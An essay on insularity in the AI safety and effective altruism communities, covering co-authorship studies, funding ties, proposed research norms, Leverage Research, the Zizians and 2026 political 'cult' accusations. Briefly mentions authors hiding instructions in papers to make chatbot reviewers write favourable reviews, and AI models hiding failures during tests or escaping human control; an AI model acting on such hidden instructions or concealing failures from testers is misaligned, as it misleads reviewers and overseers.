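Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily among co-authors, meaning the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Their measure is the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same field, and citations are not included. Homophily was 73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics and 83.1% overall. If the two fields were the same size and everyone chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50%.

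The overall figure is higher than the other two because each mixed pair is included in both fields' totals but counted only once in the overall total. The percentages imply that for every 100 pairs that cross between the fields, there are about 277 pairs within safety and 214 within ethics. The 100 mixed pairs are a smaller share of all 591 pairs than of the 377 that involve a safety author or the 314 that involve an ethics author.

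The gap is probably narrower than 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the pairs as people who work exclusively on safety or on ethics, which can't be true of the pairs that cross between the fields. If two people wrote a paper together, they can't have written only safety papers and only ethics papers respectively, so at least one of them must have written both kinds. People who had written both made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, which excluded anyone with only one paper. The study also labels authors by the papers they write, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people look more alike.

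A few people connect much of the two fields, mostly because they have a great many co-authors, whatever they work on. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still about 53%.

The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out the forum posts and preprints that most worry critics of the field's insularity. It does show that thousands of AI safety papers have gone through conference review, so the field isn't entirely cut off from academia. Ethics researchers also kept to their own field nearly as much as safety researchers did. People who write together can still disagree, as Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil did in their joint discussion of timelines.

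### Jargon, money and shared homes

Jargon may discourage disagreement because a critic who uses the wrong word sounds as if she hasn't done the reading. It certainly separates safety researchers from others who study AI. Most of the AI researchers in Field's survey barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Ethics researchers write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", though both study models whose workings are hard to see. A reader who replied to Transformer argued that researchers who speak mainly to each other never learn to explain themselves to anyone else. But nobody seems to have tested whether jargon keeps people inside the field from disagreeing, so the best evidence is Hyvärinen's description of using the right slang while keeping her doubts to herself.

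Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Donors with ties to EA also pay for much of the field's training. People move between Coefficient Giving and the organisations it might fund, as Cotra did when she left for METR. METR grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at leading AI companies, which is a potential conflict of interest when METR investigates one of those companies, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Transformer generally found that people handled such conflicts in good faith.

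The field depends less on one donor than it did. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute alone accounts for $159 million. The dataset records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, though the search covered recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones.

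Some of the new money may be less independent of the community than it looks. The dataset counts $20 million from the US National Science Foundation as government funding, but Ahmed cites what is probably the same $20 million as an example of the community getting its ideas into older institutions.

It is harder to show that funders change what researchers say. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, far less than the amount of research would suggest, which gives his claim about grantmakers little support. But companies such as Anthropic pay for such work themselves, and general grants to an organisation may also cover it, so Hendrycks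 could still be right. He is also a prominent member of the field who publicly criticised one of its favourite subjects.

Transformer's report on insularity criticises a circle of donors that includes Coefficient Giving, which the report discloses is Transformer's main funder. The funding hasn't stopped that criticism, but it means that some of the field's critics rely on a donor that also funds the field.

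The clearest example of an institution discouraging unwelcome research comes from an AI company, OpenAI, where the pressure was against discussing danger. A former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering and commented mostly on how a paper would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both accounts come from people who have left the company, but they directly describe how research was discouraged.

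Shared homes and offices are the least studied of the three. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and work beside one another. A researcher who doubts the case for AI risk may be reluctant to say so if it implies that a housemate's job is pointless. People who share an office can also settle arguments over lunch, so outsiders never hear about them. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence shows only that people live and work this way. Nobody has compared the opinions of researchers who share houses with those of researchers who don't. Close friends may even find it easier to tell each other that an idea is bad.

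### The defence of separate institutions

New fields often start with a small group of people who know one another and a donor willing to take a chance. Ahmed points out that the name "artificial intelligence" was partly a fundraising device, since the mathematician John McCarthy said he came up with it when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. AI safety researchers worked almost alone for about a decade, so it isn't surprising that they know each other well. Academics, too, marry each other so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university has a name, the "two-body problem".

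Some of the field's critics organised themselves in much the same way. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue that contains Ahmed's paper, collected work about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. They believed that computer science reviewers had rejected some of it for being too critical of the community. They used what Metcalf called a "supportive" review process, in which contributors helped review each other's papers. That doesn't make the papers wrong, but anyone who accepts this as a reasonable response to hostile reviewers can't easily condemn AI safety researchers for doing something similar.

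Critics can also repeat one another. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on earlier work when it describes AI safety as an insular community with its own terminology and sources. Its description therefore adds little independent evidence that the field is insular.

Peer review in computer science is also worse than its reputation. Reviewers read dense papers without pay, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a chatbot to write a favourable review. According to Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, most people have already seen the important papers on Twitter before a conference takes place. Researchers throughout machine learning now post preprints, and the field was already relying less on peer review when AI safety researchers moved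 away from it.

This defence justifies publishing quickly better than it justifies sharing work only with like-minded colleagues. A team in a hurry can still post its work where outsiders will see it, or pay a known sceptic to spend a week looking for mistakes. Reviewers unfamiliar with the field's habits may be slow and careless, but they are more likely to question an assumption that the whole team shares.

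### Written norms for research

The most detailed recent proposal for reform is Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie, of Lancaster University, argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because their claims are harder to prove. A developer can show that a model translates well by testing it on many sentences, and a few failures don't matter much. Someone who claims that a model will never try to escape human control has to rule out rare failures, including some that the model might hide during a test.

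Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, one of which is that somebody independent should verify important claims. Journals, funders and laboratories could use a scoring guide to judge how well a paper follows the code. For results that are dangerous or commercially secret, the code offers four levels of disclosure, so researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and nothing. The code would make it easier to check the evidence for a claim that an AI system is safe, but it wouldn't certify any system as safe.

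Navaie looked at ten alignment papers as a first test of current practice. Nine discussed their own limitations in some detail, and four reported worst-case results or performance under deliberate attack. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim.

That last result sounds worse than it is, because a paper normally comes out before anyone else can repeat the work, so counting what it cites will miss later replications. Navaie also scored all ten papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share that cite independent checks could be as high as about 28%. A larger study is under way, with at least thirty papers and a second scorer. It would be more useful if it also included ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison and searched for later replications.

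Independent checks would reduce insularity only if outsiders did the checking. Two organisations with the same funder and training could reproduce each other's results while sharing a mistaken assumption about what the results mean. Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks where safety and ethics researchers would review papers together, which would address this more directly. They admit that even the conference they wrote for, which aims to bring the two fields together, tends to put them in separate tracks.

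No journal, funder or laboratory seems to have adopted Navaie's code. He expects adoption to be difficult, because the first to adopt it will have to do extra work and publish later than competitors who haven't. Funders could remove that disadvantage by requiring everyone they fund to follow the code, which would be easiest in a field where a few funders provide so much of the money. Any author can make the kind of disclosure Crockett asked about without such an agreement, by adding a line saying who paid for the work.

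## Leverage Research and the Zizians

Shared houses and a common funder make EA insular, but two small groups on its edge became much more so, and people have called both cults. Leverage Research was a non-profit whose staff experimented on their own minds until some of them feared catching demons from one another. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom investigators have linked to six violent deaths. Their case has since come up in American political arguments about EA.

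### What Leverage was for

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011. *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (Lydia Laurenson, 2026) describes his plan, a chart of about ten boxes that starts with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ends with "Improve the world as much as possible". Anders told Jaan Tallinn that the world's worst problems persisted because people understood too little about human behaviour, not for lack of money or technology. Tallinn gave him $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several times that.

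Anders's own theory of psychology, Connection Theory, holds that people have a few basic goals and act to achieve them based on what they believe. To change a person's habit, his staff charted the links between her actions and her beliefs, then tried to change the underlying belief. An early employee, Nevin Freeman, traced his discomfort around strangers to his beliefs about whom society regards as creepy. After talking these through with a colleague, he felt much calmer in public.

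Successes like this encouraged larger hopes. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of some discipline. An anonymous friend of several members wrote in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021) that the group meant to take over the US or global government to coordinate humanity better. Members also told one another that no other organisation had a plan that could work.

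### The EA Summits and the Pareto Fellowship

Leverage helped build EA when the movement was new. In 2013 it hosted the first EA Summit, a forerunner of the EA Global conferences, at its house in Oakland, California. Thiel and Holden Karnofsky took part, and Peter Singer joined by video. People dispute how far Leverage belonged to EA. One person who knew its staff in 2013 recalled that more than half were rationalists and only one was arguably more of an effective altruist.

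The Centre for Effective Altruism sponsored the 2016 Pareto Fellowship for promising students and people early in their careers, and two of the centre's employees ran it. One former fellow commented on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* that the programme seemed to include a good deal of psychological experimentation without participants' informed consent. The fellow hadn't known that Leverage was involved and thought most of the others might not have either. If that is right, it is the closest thing in EA's history to the Moonies' practice of hiding their church's name from recruits.

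The centre lists the fellowship among its past mistakes, saying that senior managers supervised it too little and that some applicants found the interviews unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable. In late 2021 this account still didn't mention Leverage, and a LessWrong user wrote to the centre to ask why. Another user accused the centre of having sometimes lied about EA's history to avoid mentioning Leverage. A third suggested that the centre's staff may have suspected Leverage was dangerous without having evidence they could share, and may have feared that giving it credit would send more people there. But this user still thought the centre should have avoided the subject rather than give an inaccurate history.

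### Life inside

Perhaps half of Leverage's members lived in the Oakland apartment building where they worked. They signed agreements that forbade them to publish almost anything, and one got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on an unrelated subject. Each paid member had a "trainer" who was her boss, assessed her work, and also gave her something close to therapy.

By 2016, a recruiter would warn recruits that the psychological techniques could cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia and nightmares. Members also watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" several times, hoping to keep the group from becoming one.

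Around this time, Leverage brought in teachers of "bodywork", in which a practitioner touched or gestured at someone to change that person's state of mind. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, who was considered gifted at it, called a meeting about the side effects. Colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis, rashes and a dislike of being touched. Crotteau wanted to slow the research down. She told Laurenson that Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders said he had thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

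Some members came to believe that harmful mental objects, which a few called demons, could pass from one person to another. Freeman proposed putting someone behind a wall and asking a practitioner whether anyone was there. His colleagues offered other evidence, but he could always think of an ordinary explanation for it. Tee Barnett's working group told him that he was spreading these objects without knowing it and should avoid a good friend. He refused and left the group. A belief in contagious demons is unusually hard to challenge because it gives believers a reason to avoid people who don't share it.

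Anders broke up most of the organisation in June 2019.

### Curzi's account and the replies to it

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published an essay about her time there. She described months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and said she had prayed for hours most nights to rid herself of demons she had picked up from colleagues. She had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and recognised many of her other problems in a list of the after-effects of cults.

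A commenter on *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* who had visited Leverage for two months in 2014 confirmed part of this. People worked about 80 hours a week, treated Anders as a legendary thinker and planned to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk. The visitor heard no talk of demons, which fits Laurenson's account that the group grew much stranger after 2015.

Several of Curzi's former colleagues broadly supported her but disputed details, such as what the group's "séances" had involved. The most serious dispute is over whether anyone became psychotic, and nobody has made a diagnosis public. Curzi believed that at least one person had. Laurenson spoke to the person Curzi most likely meant, who denied it. Laurenson concluded there was little evidence of psychosis. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and once interned at Leverage, thought several people clearly had psychotic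 breaks.

Laurenson is close to her subject. One of her main sources, James Dama, is a close friend, and she gave a toast when he married Crotteau. She received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she dates her interest in such practices to a spiritual awakening in 2016. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris, a hostile reader, calls the circumstances of Laurenson's work propagandistic but says the work confirms what Curzi wrote about trauma. So Morris and Laurenson, a sympathetic writer, agree that the experiments hurt people.

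Anders held an internal inquiry and published its findings in 2022. According to these, many bad experiences were due to the difficulty of self-improvement and of belonging to a "complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project". Crotteau and Dama took part hoping that someone would accept responsibility, but felt that the inquiry whitewashed what had happened. Cathleen, the former head of operations, defended the project in a long essay. Leverage Research still exists in a much smaller form, and says that it now has set working hours and clear reporting lines, and keeps work separate from personal life. Many former members of the psychology programme now work as coaches, teaching its methods to private clients.

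### Leverage and the five-part test

Leverage meets some of the conditions in the five-part test drawn from Lifton and Barker. Its leaders clearly controlled information. Research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the saner groups couldn't check the others. Leaving could also mean losing a home, job, therapist and partner all at once, and some foreign members would have lost their visas.

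It is less clear whether Leverage controlled whom its members saw. It had no general rule against seeing outsiders, but many members drifted away from old friends, and Barnett's group tried to restrict whom he saw. Members openly disagreed about whether demons existed, yet Crotteau says she got into trouble for raising a safety question. Many members revered Anders, and he investigated his own organisation. But he let people pursue very different projects, and he ended the experiment himself.

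How cult-like Leverage looks depends on which of its groups one considers. One that developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve seems to have worked much like an ordinary start-up, while groups that spent their days on psychology became far more extreme. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* prefers the term "high-demand group" to "cult". Its author knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought the experiment had been deeply worthwhile.

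### The Zizians

The Zizians got their nickname from Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. LaSota attended a CFAR workshop but came to believe that CFAR and MIRI had betrayed their purpose. In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others for blocking the way to a CFAR event. About a dozen people eventually gathered around LaSota's ideas, and several lived in trucks on land in Vallejo, California, owned by Curtis Lind.

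In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) warns that any account of the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because there are no former members to interview. People who joined tended to cut themselves off from their friends. Several of Brennan's sources said the main sign that someone had joined was that they vanished from the internet for a few months and then turned up in a news story about a murder. Members also believed half of the brain could sleep while the other half stayed awake, and Brennan thinks their attempts to do this probably damaged their reasoning.

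The Zizians' most dangerous belief about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was that a person should always escalate when threatened. This has a certain logic, because nobody gains by threatening someone who is known never to give in. But suppose a tenant loses 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting it. Always fighting leaves her better off only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. It won't prevent that many if the people threatening her don't know about her policy, or if they are police officers who have to act anyway.

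Six people died in four incidents. The charges in the table are those that prosecutors had brought by the end of August 2025.

| Date and place | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo | A member of the group, whom Lind shot during an alleged attack on him with a sword | Two others charged with attempting to murder Lind, and with murder over their companion's death |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | A married couple whose daughter had ties to the group | None for the killings |
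| January 2025, Vallejo | Lind, the main witness to the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder charged with murder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and a member of the group, in a shootout at a traffic stop | The member's companion charged with murdering Maland |

At that point, no court had reached a verdict on any of the deaths. Prosecutors had charged LaSota with weapons offences and trespassing, but not with killing anyone. Brennan attributes the sword attack to the Zizians, though the accused had not yet stood trial.

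The five-part test doesn't work well for the Zizians. It covers how a group treats its members, so it can miss a group that is mainly dangerous to other people. Members were isolated, but it isn't known whether LaSota told them to be. LaSota set out the group's doctrine on a public blog, so recruits could find out what they were joining. Without accounts from former members, outsiders can't tell whether doubters suffered or how hard it was to leave. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, too little for LaSota to have had daily control.

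### Why rationalists produce such groups

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to these and similar groups. They included former partners and former clients, which gave Brennan unusual access but made the sample odd. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups did no apparent harm.

Brennan's explanation starts with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of blog posts teaching readers how to think. Brennan reads them as an implicit promise that an art of thinking exists, and that those who learn it can solve their own problems and help decide humanity's future. Some readers arrive hoping a trustworthy authority will improve their minds and give them a part in the plan. Many who end up in bad groups are poor, traumatised, mentally ill or estranged from their families, so they have fewer alternatives if the group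 mistreats them.

Rationalists also admire people who follow an idea to its conclusions and act on their goals even if that means breaking rules. This works if the idea is right. But rationalists who have learned to distrust ordinary experts may look for a better authority instead of judging for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of both groups, said they outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities".

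Many academics treat a cult's beliefs as excuses for what its leader wants. Most of the people Brennan interviewed said instead that beliefs were the core of their groups' problems. The Zizians had argued for their decision theory for years before anyone was hurt. If the charge against Snyder is true, his case also supports the interviewees' view, since he apparently had little exposure to LaSota except through writing. But other people read LaSota's blog and hurt nobody, so the ideas alone can't explain the violence.

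Brennan also found that rationalist groups did better when they had a task in the outside world, such as learning to program, and worse when members talked for hours about psychology and each other. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let comrades down. Members could not test conclusions about their own selfishness the way a programmer can test whether code runs. CFAR also developed psychological techniques, but it mostly tried them on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

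Isolation then removes the people who might object. The leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, produced agreement by choosing who talked to his critics. When a follower complained about him, he asked several others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and one said he was right, he sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the follower.

### The wish to fit in

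Habryka proposed a different explanation after FTX collapsed. He thinks that most people will adopt extreme beliefs or do terrible things if those around them reward it, and that they rarely consider finding other people to be around. This was his leading guess about cases such as FTX, Leverage and the Zizians, but he gave it no more than even odds of explaining them.

In his account, a fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible. Members who appear to live up to it gain respect. Insecure members try to show more devotion than the others. Those who find this too much leave, which raises the standard for everyone who remains.

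Suppose five members work 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 hours a week for the cause, and anyone ten or more hours below the average leaves. The average is 60, so the first two leave, which raises the average to 70. The member who works 60 hours then leaves, which raises it to 75. Nobody has worked an extra hour, but the member who works 70 hours has gone from the second most dedicated to the least. If she starts working 85 hours to keep her place, the other remaining member may feel he has to catch up.

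Members also have to guess what the standard is, and the safest guess is whatever they think the others would approve of. A group of intelligent people can therefore enforce a rule that most of them would privately reject.

Habryka wrote partly to argue against calling such groups cults. He thinks the word leads people to list sinister traits and judge a group by how many it has, without learning how things went wrong. FTX wasn't much of a cult in his view, but it did far more damage than groups that were. He would rather look for conformity, insecurity and novel ideas.

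One commenter on his post answered that EA and rationalism aren't cults but contain the ingredients for one. Anyone can leave, and LessWrong users have heavily upvoted criticism of Yudkowsky. But if the same people join a small company or shared house under an unscrupulous leader, their home and income may depend on him. The commenter thought this explained why the trouble clustered in the Bay Area and not in places like a Belgian university group. Habryka pointed out that FTX, the most harmful case by far, had few connections to the Bay Area.

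Habryka's theory seems to fit Leverage better than it fits Snyder, who may have had no group to impress. Leverage's staff competed for status, funding and partners while living and working together. But the theory does little to explain why one group overworks and another arms itself with swords. Explaining that difference requires knowing what the members believed.

### What beliefs about AI contributed

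AI played little part in what Leverage did. Most of its researchers decided early on that nobody could work on AI safely, so they ruled the subject out. Worry about AI did bring in some recruits. Freeman had been giving half his salary to people who worked on AI before he redirected the money to Anders. But the demons came from the psychological experiments, and the sense of having a unique plan to save the world didn't depend on AI.

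AI mattered more to the Zizians. One LessWrong commenter thought LaSota's basic worry was that people might build an AI system that cared only about humans and let animals or aliens suffer on an enormous scale. Brennan suggests that beliefs like this make every small act seem momentous. Someone familiar with the group said it gave members "a story in which they matter" and made an argument over the dishes feel about as serious as a gunfight with police.

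Such stakes are especially hard on people who expect AGI to kill everyone but lack the skills or health to work on AI safety. They may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. If they are depressed, they may also agree to endless debugging of their own minds, because their depression now seems like an obstacle to humanity's survival.

The same belief can also have good effects. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist shared house. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. The people around him helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

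Leverage's research groups shared a founder, a mission and often a building, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what made some go wrong. Groups with practical aims stayed fairly normal, while those that practised intensive psychology on each other often didn't. This suggests that the techniques mattered more than the mission, though people who were already troubled may have chosen the psychology groups.

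### What the community missed

An anonymous author published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* in 2018, three years before Curzi's essay. As the title suggests, the facts in it were familiar to well-connected people, but newcomers didn't know them. A commenter on *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* pointed out that established members know who is respected and who just attends, while a newcomer may assume that any confident person speaks for the community. The commenter suggested reading out warnings at public events, with examples of past abuse.

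People who knew more had reasons to keep quiet. Some had friends at Leverage, and others mentioned confidentiality agreements and legal threats. Soon after the person who wrote the 2018 post began to comment openly, they received an email saying that Anders had already guessed their identity. Grantmakers also tended to keep their low opinions of organisations to themselves. One EA group offered a reward for information after Curzi's essay, but Leverage in its original form had ended two years earlier.

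Avoiding Leverage's staff may have made things worse. The staff found they had to defend or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with people who might have questioned what was happening. Brennan therefore advises staying friends with anyone who joins a troubling group and having ordinary conversations with them. Brennan also advises newcomers to keep friends outside the community and not to get their work, housing and therapy from the same people, and advises experienced members to be honest about how few people get jobs in AI safety.

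Neither group shows that EA or rationalism is generally drifting in this direction. Both are well known because they went wrong, and nobody has counted the similar groups that didn't. One commenter in 2021 estimated that there were about 50 small EA and rationalist groups. Brennan's half-dozen can't be treated as an alarming share of those 50, because it includes informal circles, some of them harmless. One of Brennan's sources suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about.

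Brennan thinks people in EA defer in the same way, but that this leads only to badly reasoned opinions about charities. A student on an introductory fellowship may trust her facilitator too much, as a Leverage trainee might have trusted her trainer. But the facilitator sees her for an hour or two a week, and isn't her employer, landlord or therapist.

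## The cult accusation in American politics in 2026

Brennan and Habryka wrote about troubled groups in a community they knew well. In September 2026, politicians and newspapers began to use the word "cult" for EA as a whole, during a debate about how fast companies should develop AI.

### From a resignation to a slogan

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his best-known claim, that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He told CNN that current models couldn't do this. He feared a future system that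 could improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

Some of his former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, called the thread "very worth reading", according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies broadly agreed.

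President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, two days later that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes what administration officials did next. The Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organisations linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

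People disagree about who first connected the call for a slowdown with EA. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, thinks Michael was the first to do so publicly, on 15 September. The right-wing writer DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, gives more credit to users of X. They suspected that the reaction to Coxon's thread was a campaign, looked up who funded non-profits such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists.

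The following week, a memo about EA began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. The memo said that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network.

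### How officials and the press used the word

Of those speaking for the government, Michael came closest to calling EA a cult. He told Fox News that promoters of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" were part of a campaign to scare people into irrational decisions. With that phrase, he was describing their beliefs about the future, not accusing anyone of isolating recruits or punishing them for doubting.

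The press used the word more freely. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", while the Daily Caller, a conservative website, used the phrase "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The libertarian magazine Reason devoted part of a podcast, *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026), to the question. A second Post story covered the love life of Nate Soares, who is president of MIRI and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reported that his partner is a well-known sex writer. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) points out that the story barely discussed his work.

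Some commentators cited the Zizians as evidence for the cult accusation. Malone News' *The Tech Boys’ New Religions* calls them the most disturbing example of a wider set of beliefs about AI, digital immortality and simulated universes. But the Zizians were about a dozen people who broke with the rationalist community, so we can't infer from them how thousands of students come to worry about AI.

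### What the critics alleged

Most of the accusations have little to do with how newcomers form their beliefs.

| Allegation | Evidence offered | Bearing on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| EA reaches odd moral conclusions | Essays and research that effective altruists have published | Slight, because it shows what some members think but not how they came to think it |
| EA donors coordinate the warnings about AI | Grants, shared employers and the timing of posts | Indirect, because people with one funder may look like independent sources |
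| EA has too much political influence | Lobbying and campaign donations | Very little |
| Members take their beliefs on trust | Job adverts, paid organisers and offers of career help | Direct |

The memo's line about shrimp belongs in the first row. DataRepublican cites a more specific example, estimates from Rethink Priorities in which 32 shrimp have the same "moral weight" as one human, and fairly adds that Rethink Priorities doesn't present these as ratios of absolute worth. Many people will still find the comparison repellent, but the researchers published it under their own names, which a group trying to hide its strange conclusions from recruits would be unlikely to do.

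The most detailed case for coordination comes from a student newspaper. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* found that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including Kokotajlo and a lawyer at Encode AI. Encode AI had helped organise a July open letter from 1,300 AI company employees who wanted a slowdown.

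The timing is good evidence that Coxon planned his publicity and told some people about it beforehand, much as anyone who gives a newspaper an exclusive interview does. It is much weaker evidence that EA directed him. The Stanford Review links many of the other people in its story to EA through their donors, former jobs, romantic partners and EA Forum accounts, but it reports no such ties for Coxon. A Forum account is also weak evidence of a tie to EA, since critics of EA can open one too. And Coxon attacked Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which fits poorly with the theory that the campaign served Anthropic.

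The funding links matter to a newcomer who hears warnings from METR, Redwood Research and an open letter, because sources that share donors may not be independent. That is a reason to read their evidence, and METR and Redwood had published 91 pages of it on the break-in at Hugging Face.

Michael complained about the money that EA was spending in Washington. The Stanford Review looked at campaign donations and reported that a Democrat and a Republican who introduced AI bills in Congress on 23 July had both taken money from Anthropic. This may help explain the bills, but it doesn't explain why newcomers to EA come to fear AI.

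### The evidence on beliefs taken on trust

Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls EA a "secular cult" and says it often attracts intelligent, largely apolitical undergraduates by offering them a simple way to pursue humanity's highest calling. Those undergraduates resemble Bob, the student Hawking invented in 2022. But the piece is mostly about the movement's moral views, such as a 2015 article's argument that killing wild predators could reduce animal suffering.

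The Harvard Salient tried harder to show how students change their minds. It says that EA organisations have "built a system designed to indoctrinate". Its evidence includes a job listing in which the Centre for Effective Altruism sought campus organisers who could build rapport with students and knew which ways of presenting EA "might draw the most people". The Salient also says that paid graduates attend classes and pose as undergraduates.

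If organisers do that, it is serious, because deception about who is recruiting is one of the clearest signs of a high-control group. The Salient asked the Network for EA Support and Training, which advises Harvard's EA club, about some of its claims. One co-president, Sarah Bluhm, replied that attending classes was not part of any role there. The other, Matt Reardon, agreed that it wasn't central to the job but said he wouldn't object if organisers were welcome in the class. Neither of them confirmed that anyone had posed as a student. The club has "Effective Altruism" in its name, so a student who joins for the career advice can at least look up what she is joining.

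The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the club's faculty advisers, told the magazine he knew of no "ideological litmus test" for its fellowships and would step down if he thought the club was more concerned with longtermism and AI doom than with effective charity. But he also said he wasn't involved in its decisions, so he may not be well placed to notice. The job listing shows what the employer hoped for, but finding out what students came to believe, and why, would require asking them. The best evidence on that still comes from insiders such as Banerjee.

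Coxon told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic talked about the "endgame" and said the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". These are the kind of stock phrases Lifton described, and a new employee could easily pick them up. But Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. People who only pretend to believe something to fit in should sound less convinced in private. He was describing conversations among colleagues, though, and a doubter might have kept quiet there too.

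In Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die*, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compares asking Coxon about extinction to "asking your AC guy about climate change". He has a point, since training a large model doesn't make someone an expert on whether people could control a much more capable one. Coxon may have taken parts of the argument on trust, but so may Delangue and Huang, who have no more experience of superintelligence than Coxon does.

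Fear of AI has also spread well beyond EA groups. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll which found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Few of them can have taken an introductory EA fellowship, so the belief doesn't require one. Many have probably never examined the arguments either.

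### Critics of both sides

Some of EA's harshest critics also oppose Trump. Émile Torres once knew people in the field of existential risk and disagreed with a colleague there who called EA "the devil", but changed sides within months. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult". Torres had made that case in a long article in December 2025, nine months before the administration's campaign, so Torres can't have been repeating the slogan.

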